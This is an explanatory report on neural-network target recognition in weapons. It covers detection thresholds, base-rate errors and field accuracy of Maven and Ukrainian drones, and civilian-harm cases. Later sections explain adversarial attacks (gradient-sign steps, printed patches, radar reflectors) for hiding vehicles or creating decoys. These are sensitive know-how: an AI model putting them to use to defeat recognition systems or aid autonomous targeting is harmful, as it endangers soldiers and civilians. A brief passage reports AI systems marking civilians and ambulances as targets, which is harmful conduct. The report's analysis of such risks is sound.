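# Security risks of learned target-recognition models in weapons systems

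## What is a learned target-recognition model, and how do weapons use one?

Automatic target recognition uses software to find objects of military interest in images or other sensor data and label each by type, such as tank, truck, radar or ship. Armed forces and their laboratories have worked on it for about half a century. Early systems followed rules and templates that engineers wrote by hand. Current ones mostly rely on neural networks, which learn from examples, and some of those networks now run inside small, expendable drones. A trained network that does this job is called a target-recognition model, or "the model" for short.

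The change matters for security because nobody wrote down the rule such a network uses to tell a tank from a tractor, so nobody can read the rule and check it. An opponent can search for images on which the network fails, tamper with its training examples, or extract it from a crashed drone and study it.

Target recognition has two stages: detection, which finds where an object may be, and classification, which decides what kind of object it is. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this division in radar work to a system proposed in 1993 by Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. A fast first pass discarded empty background, a second removed clutter that resembled a target, and the last assigned a category, at best a particular type of aircraft. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous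 Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds a third stage, tracking, which follows each object as it moves.

A detector is a model that outputs the position and kind of every object in an image. A classifier gives one label to an image already cropped to a single object. Many laboratory studies test classifiers, which skip the step of finding the target that a weapon searching for its own target must perform.

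### How a network learns its weights

To a computer an image is a grid of numbers. A neural network multiplies and adds those numbers through many successive layers until only the answer remains, and the multipliers are its weights. They start out random. In training, a program feeds in an image that a person has labelled, compares the network's output with the label, and computes a loss: a single number that is large when the output is wrong. Suppose the image shows a tank and the network gives "tank" a score of 0.2. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of that score, here about 1.6. At a score of 0.9 it would be about 0.1. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves each weight a little way in that direction:

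new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

Training stops when the weights settle, after many thousands of images, and the network is then used with its weights fixed. The smaller published versions of YOLOv5, a popular open-source detector, have only a few million weights, which fit in a file of several megabytes. Anyone who has that file and the network's structure has a complete copy of the model.

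A trained target-recognition network stores on board only the weights learned from its training images, not the images themselves, which is why its mistakes can be hard to predict from those images. A common description of these systems is therefore slightly inaccurate. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes a computer that compares the camera picture with examples uploaded beforehand. That description fits older template matching well.

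A model's performance still depends almost entirely on the examples it was trained on. Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, trained its first models in 2022 on footage from fixed cameras along major roads. Those models became much less useful when the front moved and the footage began to come from drones, with different angles, resolutions and object sizes. According to CSIS, the team then wrote labelling standards that covered resolution and season, and reserved a collection of images for testing. That collection shows a given Russian tank with different paint, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone netting. The team also found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model.

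### One frame, from camera to steering

If a drone's camera delivers 30 frames a second, its computer has about 33 milliseconds to process each one. A frame can hold several million pixels, so software first shrinks it to save time. A distant vehicle may then cover only a few dozen pixels.

The network turns this smaller picture into thousands of candidate boxes. In a detector of the YOLOv5 kind, each box carries four numbers for its position and size, a score for whether it holds any object, and a score for each class on a fixed list. Multiplying the object score by the highest class score gives the box's confidence, a number between 0 and 1. The software discards every box below a set confidence threshold. Where several boxes overlap on the same object, it keeps the one with the highest confidence. The remaining boxes might be labeled "truck, 0.81" and "car, 0.64".

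A tracker then links the truck's box in this frame to its box in the last one. If the truck is the target, a guidance routine measures how far the box is from the center of the frame and sends a correction to the autopilot, which turns the drone. The process repeats with each new frame.

The confidence score is one more output of the network's weights, and a score of 0.81 does not mean that 81 out of 100 such boxes hold a truck. Networks can give high scores to objects unlike anything in their training images. They also can only assign labels from their list of classes. If the list has trucks and tanks but no tractors, a tractor either gets the label of the highest-scoring listed class or falls below the threshold and is not reported.

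### The threshold and the two kinds of error

A false negative is a real target that the model misses. A false positive is something else that the model labels as a target. Raising the threshold can reduce false positives, but it can also increase false negatives. In an invented example, a frame contains six tanks, to which a detector gives confidences of 0.95, 0.88, 0.81, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.34. The frame also contains a tractor (0.72), a lorry carrying pipes (0.58), a shed (0.41) and a boulder (0.22), all with "tank" as their best label.

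| Threshold | Tanks found | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

No threshold removes both errors, because the tractor scores higher than three of the real tanks. Removing both would require a model that better separates tanks from non-tanks. The threshold is a setting outside the model's weights, so the same model can identify targets more readily in one weapon than in another.

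A detector's accuracy also depends on what is in the area it surveys. If the same detector, at a threshold of 0.50, flies over a village that contains the tractor, the lorry, the shed and the boulder but no tanks, it wrongly reports two tanks. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the mix of objects it was measured on, and how a model performs in combat is a separate question from how it scores on a test set. An opponent need only push a vehicle's score below the threshold to hide it, or a decoy's score above the threshold to have it reported as a target.

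### Visible light, infrared and radar

Most small drones carry ordinary cameras, which are cheap and show shape, colour and texture in detail. Training pictures are also easy to find. For example, the Ukrainian company ZIR trained its model on open-source data. Darkness, fog, rain and snow degrade the picture.

Infrared cameras record heat, so they work at night and can show when a vehicle's engine is warm from recent use. Operators of the X10D, a drone made by the American firm Skydio, can use its thermal camera to check whether a vehicle was recently active or is abandoned. Bad weather hampers infrared cameras too.

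Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, builds an image from radar echoes collected along a flight path. It supplies its own illumination and works in nearly all weather, day and night. The images are hard to read because metal edges and corners appear as bright points, grainy noise called speckle covers the scene, and the geometry is distorted. Zhou and colleagues warn that methods developed for photographs do not always work on SAR images without adaptation. The differences from photographs also matter to anyone trying to fool the model, since a coat of paint that transforms a photograph may barely alter a radar image.

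### A type of object is not a side

ZIR's model can label infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. These labels identify the type of object but not whether it is Russian or Ukrainian. Both armies drive T-72 tanks, capture each other's vehicles, and use civilian cars and vans. An object's type indicates its side only where the two sides own different equipment, and only until one side captures some of the other's.

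Markings can help with recognition. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) relays a Ukrainian radio-warfare specialist's account of six Russian drones that flew together with differently coloured wings, apparently so that they could recognise one another. This method still relies on appearance, so anyone with paint and a photograph of the markings can copy them.

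Identification friend or foe, a radio method that military aircraft have used since the Second World War, relies on a secret key rather than appearance. One side transmits a coded query, and a transponder on the friendly aircraft uses the key to compute and return the matching reply. An enemy that only looks like a friend can't produce that reply. However, the method can only confirm friends, because a target that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a friend with a broken transponder or a civilian car that never had one. A recognition model labels everything in view, including objects that carry no radio, but its only evidence of allegiance is what the sensor picks up.

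### Three uses

In the first use, the model sorts surveillance images for human analysts. The Maven Smart System, a US government platform that Palantir develops, combines drone video, satellite imagery, intelligence reports and maps for analysts and commanders. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). The wider Maven programme uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in large volumes of video and pictures, according to ExecutiveBiz's *ECS' John Heneghan on Supporting NGA's Maven Program*.

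Such a model's output goes through a person before any weapon is used, but its errors can still cause harm. US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, or roughly one every three minutes. Maven processes text as well as images, so it is unclear from that figure how many of the targets a model first detected. But at that pace, people may have little time to question a detection. Objects the model misses are even harder to catch. Ukraine's VEZHA video service, for example, uses models to rank live drone feeds by activity, so feeds that appear to show empty fields drop down the list, where fewer people are likely to look.

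In the second use, a person picks the target and software locks on to it. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that the operator identifies the target by eye and marks it, and that the drone carries on alone if jamming then cuts the link. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells one such system, the TFL-1, as a module that fits various drones. In 2026 Ukraine's defence technology agency, Brave1, tested similar guidance from seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without its pilot. První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026) reports that six manufacturers passed and that the operator still decides whether to switch on the autonomous mode.

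A weapon can lock on to a target without a target-recognition model. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a version of the mass-produced Russian Molniya drone that follows a moving patch that contrasts with its background, without classifying it. This drone can lose its target, but it cannot misclassify a bus as a troop carrier.

In the third use, the model chooses the target on board. The Russian V2U attack drone carries a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar machines, and reportedly runs YOLOv5. Early examples had a mobile-network modem. Those that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no communication equipment, so no operator could have confirmed a target after launch. CSIS says the V2U recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion rather than by semantic classification. That is odd for a drone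 running YOLOv5, which normally outputs a class label, and the Institute for the Study of War describes the V2U as classifying objects.

Only this last use fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross use nearly the same words. A weapon can fly without a pilot and still not meet this definition. Outlook India (2026) describes Ukrainian interceptor drones that carry out most of an interception by themselves after an operator has chosen the target and ordered the attack. Officials often speak of a human "in the loop" (approving each attack), "on the loop" (able to intervene) or "out of the loop", but these labels have no agreed legal meaning. The type of airframe doesn't show whether a weapon is autonomous either.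 According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, in May 2026 Russia began testing Molniya drones that pick their own aim point, and one of them killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia that July.

### Where the model sits, and what an attacker has to work with

A model that sorts images for analysts can stay on servers far from the front, where an opponent would have to break into a network to get it. A weapon that must keep working when jamming cuts its radio link has to carry the model with it. Ukrainian and Russian drones store the weights in the memory of an onboard computer, often in a module about the size of a bar of soap, so the other side can recover them when a drone crashes without exploding.

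Evasion means changing what the sensor picks up so that a trained model gives the wrong answer. The kind of attack an opponent can make depends on how much access they have to the model. A white-box attack is made with full knowledge of the model, and a black-box attack is made without access to it. An attacker can also develop an attack on a stand-in model, called a surrogate. If the attack then works against a different model, it is said to transfer.

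NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes among black-box attacks those where the attacker can submit inputs and read the model's answers, as with a commercial online image service. An attacker on the ground can't query a drone in flight this way and sees at most where it goes. Without a captured copy, the attacker therefore depends heavily on developing attacks on a surrogate model that transfer to the drone's model. With a captured copy, the attacker has the model's structure and weights, though usually not its training images. That would count as "gray-box" access in NIST's general scheme, but NIST's account of white-box evasion requires only the structure and weights.

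## How reliably do these models tell hostile from friendly when no one interferes?

Suppose a detector surveys 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are hostile. It flags 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That gives, on average, 45 correct flags and 47.5 wrong ones. Slightly more than half of the flagged vehicles are therefore not hostile, although each error rate sounds low.

Harmless vehicles outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1 here, so a small share of them makes as many flags as nearly all the hostile ones. Statisticians call the hostile share of the total the base rate. If p is the base rate, c the share of hostile vehicles that the model catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then:

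share of flags that are right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

| Hostile vehicles per 1,000 | Catch rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 90% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 50 | 45% | 22.5 | 47.5 | 32% |
| 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |

In the third row, the enemy has disguised its vehicles well enough to halve the catch rate, and nothing else has changed. Only about 22 of 70 flags are now right. The number of wrongly flagged vehicles stays the same, but each may be more likely to be attacked. A unit with 40 drones that attacked flagged vehicles at random, without checking them, would hit about 21 wrong ones before the disguise and about 27 after it.

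Plain accuracy, the share of all vehicles labelled correctly, does not reflect this problem. The detector in the second row is 94.75% accurate, but a program that called every vehicle harmless would be 95% accurate and never find a target. At this base rate, the detector would have to wrongly flag about 0.5% of harmless vehicles, instead of 5%, for nine in ten of its flags to be right.

The meaning of a published error rate also depends on what it is a share of. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound. If this means that 1.6% of its alerts are false, an air-defence crew can trust nearly every alert. But if it means that 1.6% of harmless sounds set off an alert, false alerts could easily outnumber real ones, because the microphones pick up far more sounds from cars, birds and people than from missiles.

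### Ordinary causes of error

A network learns whatever features correlate with a label in its training images, and these can include the background. If it is trained on photos of tanks on sand, for example, it may learn to associate sand with tanks. Project Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

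Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The viewing angle also matters. From the side, a tank shows its tracks, turret and gun, but from directly above it looks like a rectangle with a line sticking out, as do some lorries. This was part of the difficulty Ukraine's Avengers team had when it moved from roadside cameras to drone footage.

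Overconfident scores make such errors harder to catch. A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was about 25% accurate in real conditions, but its confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the figures, attributed the poor accuracy to training on the wrong data. If 90% was the average score, raising the confidence threshold for accepting detections would have helped little, because the wrong detections would have averaged about 0.87 even if every correct one had scored 1.0.

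Part of the cause is how networks learn. Raising the score for the correct label from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss by about nine tenths, so training keeps raising scores for images that the network already labels correctly. Training does not force scores down for images unlike those in the training set.

Shared equipment causes a different kind of error, in which the model identifies a vehicle's type correctly but its side incorrectly. Suppose an area holds 50 hostile T-72s and 20 friendly ones, some of them captured. A model that recognises every T-72 and treats the type as hostile flags all 70 tanks, including the 20 friendly ones. Better recognition of types cannot reduce the number of friendly tanks flagged, and every further tank that friendly forces capture and use increases it.

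Soldiers make this mistake too. UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони, "щоб перестрахуватися"* reports that Ukrainian troops sometimes shoot down or jam their own drones, or cut the cables of fibre-optic ones, because they can't tell whose they are. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics counts friendly fire and friendly jamming among the main causes of equipment losses at the front. He thinks the losses are justified, since a soldier has little time to decide about a drone less than 100 metres away. To reduce them, drone crews sometimes tell neighbouring units when and where they will fly, and Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, has a layer for tracking Ukrainian drones. Both remedies rely on information from the drone's own side rather than on its appearance.

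### Maven against human analysts

In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. At face value, the model made two and a half times as many errors per object as the analysts.

The comparison is hard to interpret because Military Times does not report the mix of objects in the test, how many of the errors were missed targets rather than false alarms, or how long the analysts had for each image. Engineers have presumably retrained the models since, so the figures may understate what Maven can do at the end of 2026.

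Speed complicates the comparison further. Suppose an analyst checks 100 images an hour and a model checks 10,000. At the 2024 rates, the analyst gets 84 right and 16 wrong, while the model gets 6,000 right and 4,000 wrong. A commander who is short of targets may prefer the model, but someone has to sort out its 4,000 errors, and people can check only a small part of that many.

Ihor Matviyuk, a director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets on his front because all of them are camouflaged. He thinks it suits large offensives, in which vehicles move in the open. His estimate is informal, and it doesn't measure performance without interference. Such a baseline is rarely available at the front, because armies were already hiding their vehicles from human observers before these models existed.

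### What the hit rates from Ukraine measure

Reported figures are much higher for systems that steer a drone through the last part of its flight. In interviews for a 2025 CSIS study, people in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Success here means a hit within a "reasonable radius", so the drone will probably strike the tank or the trench, but not necessarily a weak spot.

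The size of the gain depends on which pilots the system is compared with. Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. Guidance roughly doubles the success rate compared with the best pilots. These numbers come from interviews, some with people who make such systems, and not from a count of strikes. Still, it is easy to believe that guidance helps. Jamming cuts the radio link, the video can lag by two or three seconds, and a moving target leaves little time to correct the course. Onboard software helps with all three problems.

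Two other figures have weaker support. DroneXL traces the claimed direct-hit rate of over 70% for the Bumblebee, an attack drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to a sales pamphlet. The figure of up to 95% for Merops, an interceptor from the same venture, comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister. Merops targets long-range Shahed attack drones in the air, which is probably easier for a model than finding a vehicle among farm machinery, because few other objects in the sky look like a Shahed.

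In *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025), a captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade and other technicians described AI-enhanced weapons as brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. In a strike near the village of Borysivka, a Bumblebee drone reached a warehouse after Russian jammers had stopped two piloted drones, and it exploded against an outside wall. A tally of hits would probably include this strike, although nobody could tell whether it had harmed any Russian soldiers.

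Early systems also lost targets they had already locked on to. Footage published in January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then veering off at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Systems have since improved, and six of the seven in Brave1's 2026 test locked on to a moving target from beyond that distance. Drones with such software remain a small share of the millions that both sides have launched, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), and no reliable count of them exists.

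### Hitting the object and choosing it

Nearly all of these hit rates cover only what happens after a person has picked the target. They measure how often the drone reached that target, so a weapon with a perfect hit rate can still strike the wrong things.

A guidance module's hit rate does not measure how well it tells hostile from friendly. In a test flight that The New York Times watched, a pilot was trying out Underdog, a module that lets a drone follow whatever the pilot selects on the screen. When he turned the drone to face the van he was sitting in, the screen briefly showed the van as something he could lock on to. He steered away, but if he had selected the van by mistake, a direct hit on it would have raised the module's hit rate.

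On 28 February 2026 a US Tomahawk missile hit a school next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials blamed human analysts, who had missed public information about the school and changes in satellite pictures, including new walls and a separate entrance. By that account the missile hit its assigned target. Albergotti argues that software which compares old and new satellite images could have caught the error. This is a fair point in favour of learned models, since people also choose wrong targets and a model that spots changes could help them choose better. When Military Times reported on the strike in March, members of Congress who had asked about the role of AI were still waiting for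 an official explanation.

During the 2019 raid in Syria on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, identifies the people inside as three farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never published the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was in it. If Barakat's account is right, the error lay in what people took the vehicle to be.

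### Do fielded models try to judge allegiance?

Published descriptions of drone software suggest that most fielded models do not tell hostile from friendly. Like ZIR's model, the Bumblebee's software picks out types of object: foot soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and aerial drones. X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, has trained software to find oil tanks, warships and parked aircraft, whose location usually shows which side they belong to. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets on their own and still relied on people to do so.

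Maven's map may be an exception. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson described it as showing white dots, each with information that includes whether the object is friendly or hostile. But that label could come from intercepted signals, a written report or a person rather than a recognition model.

Telling a combatant from a protected person requires still more context, such as whether someone is wounded or treating the wounded. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* reported a test by the US company Vals AI in which leading AI systems marked civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as strike targets. At least one of the pictures was AI-generated, and the test did not use the small networks that run on drones, so it gives no error rate for any weapon. But it suggests that current leading general-purpose systems would not solve the problem, even though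 they can take in far more context than a drone's detector.

### The Ukrainian test against soldiers

In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the head of Aero Center, described an experiment from two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in which drones chose their targets without human input. According to OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest*, a unit launched ten quadcopters with orders to fly three to five kilometres towards the front and then switch to a "Terminator" mode, in which an onboard model searched for people, buildings and vehicles and attacked them. The unit had no contact with the drones and received no pictures from them.

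Piloted drones later flew over the area and, according to Kokhanovskyi, found a few dead soldiers and one truck. No video shows the attacks, so the unit inferred that the autonomous drones had caused the losses. Kokhanovskyi was not present, and the Ukrainian ministries of defence and foreign affairs did not answer questions about the test.

Even if every detail is accurate, the test shows little about telling friend from foe. Kokhanovskyi said the unit expected everything in the area to die, so the planners had in effect identified the targets by choosing the area. In terms of the opening example, they assumed a base rate of 100%, and at that rate no flag can be wrong. A civilian, a retreating Ukrainian or a soldier trying to surrender would have made that assumption false, and the drones had no way to detect this. No one recorded how many of the ten drones missed. InternetUA's *Україна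 провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), drawing on Ars Technica, adds that it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots and that such a mission risks hitting friendly troops or civilians. The Russian drone that killed civilians in Zaporizhzhia also attacked an area people had chosen in advance.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

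Records of who died in the strikes would test targeting better than any hit rate. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Maven arrived there in December 2017. Shabibi's study, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts.

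| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, but strikes more than doubled, so most of the increase came from the additional strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 or so deaths reflect deadlier strikes. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is also uncertain, because it is based on about nine harmful strikes before and a little over thirty after, and chance alone could produce a gap of this size with numbers that small.

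The study has no comparison group, and other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so nobody outside it can compare strikes with and without the model. Shabibi acknowledges these limits and concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data also cannot show that Maven increased harm.

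The early models should have had an advantage in Somalia, since engineers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. The very low accuracy figures in Manson's book are for new terrain, and The Intercept does not apply them to Somalia.

The death counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as of February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child hit in April 2018. The command's internal files listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 alone that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

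## How can an adversary make a model misread what it sees?

Suppose a simple model decides whether an image shows a tank. It multiplies each of 1,000 numbers from the image by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "tank", and a total below zero means "no tank". Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one picture of a tank scores +0.3.

An adversary now shifts every input by 0.05, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but all 1,000 shifts together lower it by 0.5, from +0.3 to −0.2. The model no longer detects a tank, although no single input has changed much.

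Random shifts of the same size would do almost nothing, because about half would raise the score and half would lower it. They would typically move the total by about 0.016, some thirty times less. A model can therefore cope well with a grainy camera and still fail against a calculated change. The worst-case change is:

change in score = ε × m × n

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any one input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stressed n in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The limit on each input does not depend on n, but the total effect grows with n, and an image has a great many inputs.

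### From one sum to a deep network

A deep network has no single list of weights that leads from pixels to score, so the adversary needs another way to find out which way to push each pixel. The calculus used in training supplies it, except that an attack holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss would change if each pixel moved. The gradient-sign method then takes one step:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

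The original image is x and the altered one is x'. L is the loss for the correct label, and its gradient, ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each pixel. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each slope, so every pixel changes by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction makes the correct label less likely. An image altered by this kind of calculation is an adversarial example.

When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on several networks, one misread 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits, although people could still read the digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so a high confidence threshold would have filtered out few of them. Later attacks usually repeat the step many times, recomputing the gradient each time and trimming the total change back to the allowed size.

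Goodfellow and colleagues argued that reasoning about a simple sum applies even to a network with dozens of layers, because engineers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. A common part, for example, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Linearity alone does not explain why small changes in certain directions can fool a network. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that a network's output bends more along the attack direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the linear account predicts. The attack can still work because the gradient only has to point roughly towards a higher loss.

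### From pixels to printed patterns

An opponent who could edit the pixels inside a drone's computer would already control the computer and could do damage in simpler ways. Someone on the ground without that access controls only the scene in front of the camera. Chen points out in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* that an attack without hacking has to enter through the sensor, for example as a texture or coating on the target.

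Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues noted in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that adversarial examples made by the standard methods often stopped working after a slight change of angle or light. Their solution, Expectation over Transformation, looks for a pattern that works on average over many viewing conditions. At each step, a program draws a random set of conditions, such as angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and simulates how the object would look under them. It then computes the gradient back through the simulated camera to the object's surface and adjusts the colours slightly.

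"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle with a surface computed to make a classifier identify it as a rifle, a label chosen at random. In 100 photographs from many angles, the classifier identified it as a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and recognised the turtle twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was identified as one in 59 of 100 photographs. The wider the range of conditions an attack must survive, the larger the change to the object generally has to be.

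An adversarial patch is a conspicuous printed or painted pattern, confined to one area and computed to mislead a model. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made a patch about 40 centimetres square that hides the person holding it from a detector. They started from random colours and adjusted the patch while keeping the detector's weights fixed. Their loss combined the detector's highest score for the presence of any object, a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, and a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. During optimisation they randomly rotated, resized and brightened the patch and added noise to it.

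With the patch added to test images, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found without it. With a patch of random noise covering the same area, it found 87%. Comparing the two figures separates the effect of the calculated pattern from the effect of covering part of a person.

### What printing and distance remove

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured some of these losses for decals on vehicle roofs, mostly in a simulated city viewed from the air. When they printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the scan was about 46% less colourful than the original. Distance also removes fine detail. At the height they designed the decal for, each camera pixel spanned about seven dots of the pattern, so the camera averaged away any texture finer than a pixel.

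When the researchers restricted the calculation to colours the printer could produce, the attack became stronger against three of six models that mark which pixels belong to a vehicle, and weaker against some others. They tested two possible explanations, that the palette was duller or that it was smaller, and the results supported neither.

The camera's distance and angle mattered much more. Against one of the models used to compute the decal, the attack succeeded on 69% of vehicles seen from almost directly above at 19 to 30 metres, but on only 4% of those seen from more than 50 metres. Success also fell from 29% when the camera pointed nearly straight down to zero when it was more than 60 degrees off vertical.

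Detectors were harder to fool. None of the four failed more than 2.6 percentage points more often with the computed decal than with an ordinary decal of the same size. The researchers then photographed printed decals on model cars, at distances scaled to match real flying heights. The decal fooled the detector in none of the 21 pairs of photographs taken within the simulated range of heights. That sample is too small to rule out a success rate of up to 13%, and the test did not cover full-sized vehicles.

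The best place for an adversarial pattern can also differ between digital tests and the real world. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), the best digital attack put patterned strips on the ground around a car and cut the detector's object score by about 86% on average. When Woo and Lee printed the patterns and photographed them from above, a patch on the roof worked better because the camera could see it more consistently. Simulating weather while computing the patterns did not reliably help.

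### Radar needs different echoes

Paint barely affects a SAR image, so an opponent has to change the radar echoes, for instance by adding strong reflectors. Changing individual pixels is also not physically realistic, because the echo from even a small reflector spreads over several pixels.

In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) searched for reflectors to add to the scene instead of pixels to change. They used a standard physical model that treats a vehicle's echo as the sum of echoes from many separate points and surfaces, each with a position, a strength and a type of shape, such as a corner, cylinder or edge. Their program adjusted these properties for a few simulated extra reflectors, computed the resulting radar image, and repeated this until the classifier's output changed.

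Adding one reflector to a radar image fooled eight networks in 53.7% of cases on average, two did so in 77.1% and three in 87.2%. In one example, a classifier labelled a rocket launcher as a tank with 97% confidence. These changes also survived filtering and random noise better than pixel changes did. However, the reflectors were added by computer to images from MSTAR, a public US collection of radar pictures of military vehicles. A real reflector would also have to work from any direction the radar might view it.

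Some SAR attacks have no obvious physical form. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) slightly warps radar images, distorting the background more than the vehicle. It exploits the tendency of SAR models to rely on the ground around a vehicle. With full knowledge of each network, the attack fooled eight networks in 79% of cases on average. An opponent cannot warp the ground itself, and the paper calls physical use of the attack challenging. It suggests that deceptive jamming, which feeds a radar false signals, might one day offer a way.

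### Hiding, decoys and friendly fire

An attack on a target-recognition model can have three aims. The attacker may want the model to miss a hostile vehicle. They may want it to identify a shed or an empty field as a tank, which wastes the other side's weapons and can endanger anyone nearby. Or they may want it to label a friendly unit as hostile, so that the unit's own side attacks it.

Most published work concerns hiding objects from detectors. Woo and Lee explicitly aimed to lower the detector's confidence, not to make it misclassify the object. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes many patches that hide people from cameras, and one that makes a detector miss every object in an image, wherever the patch is placed in it. Chen found that most military research on adversarial examples did not go beyond the detection stage.

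Chen used a commercial wargame to estimate how adversarial patterns could affect a whole mission, in which one side attacked the other's airfield with reconnaissance aircraft and fighters. Without the patterns, the attackers found the airfield in one second and destroyed it in about six minutes. With them, detection took 358 seconds, the attackers lost four aircraft and the mission failed. Chen assumed that the patterns would work and had the software make the airfield harder to recognise, so the result is only an estimate of how much a force that relies on automatic recognition could lose if they did.

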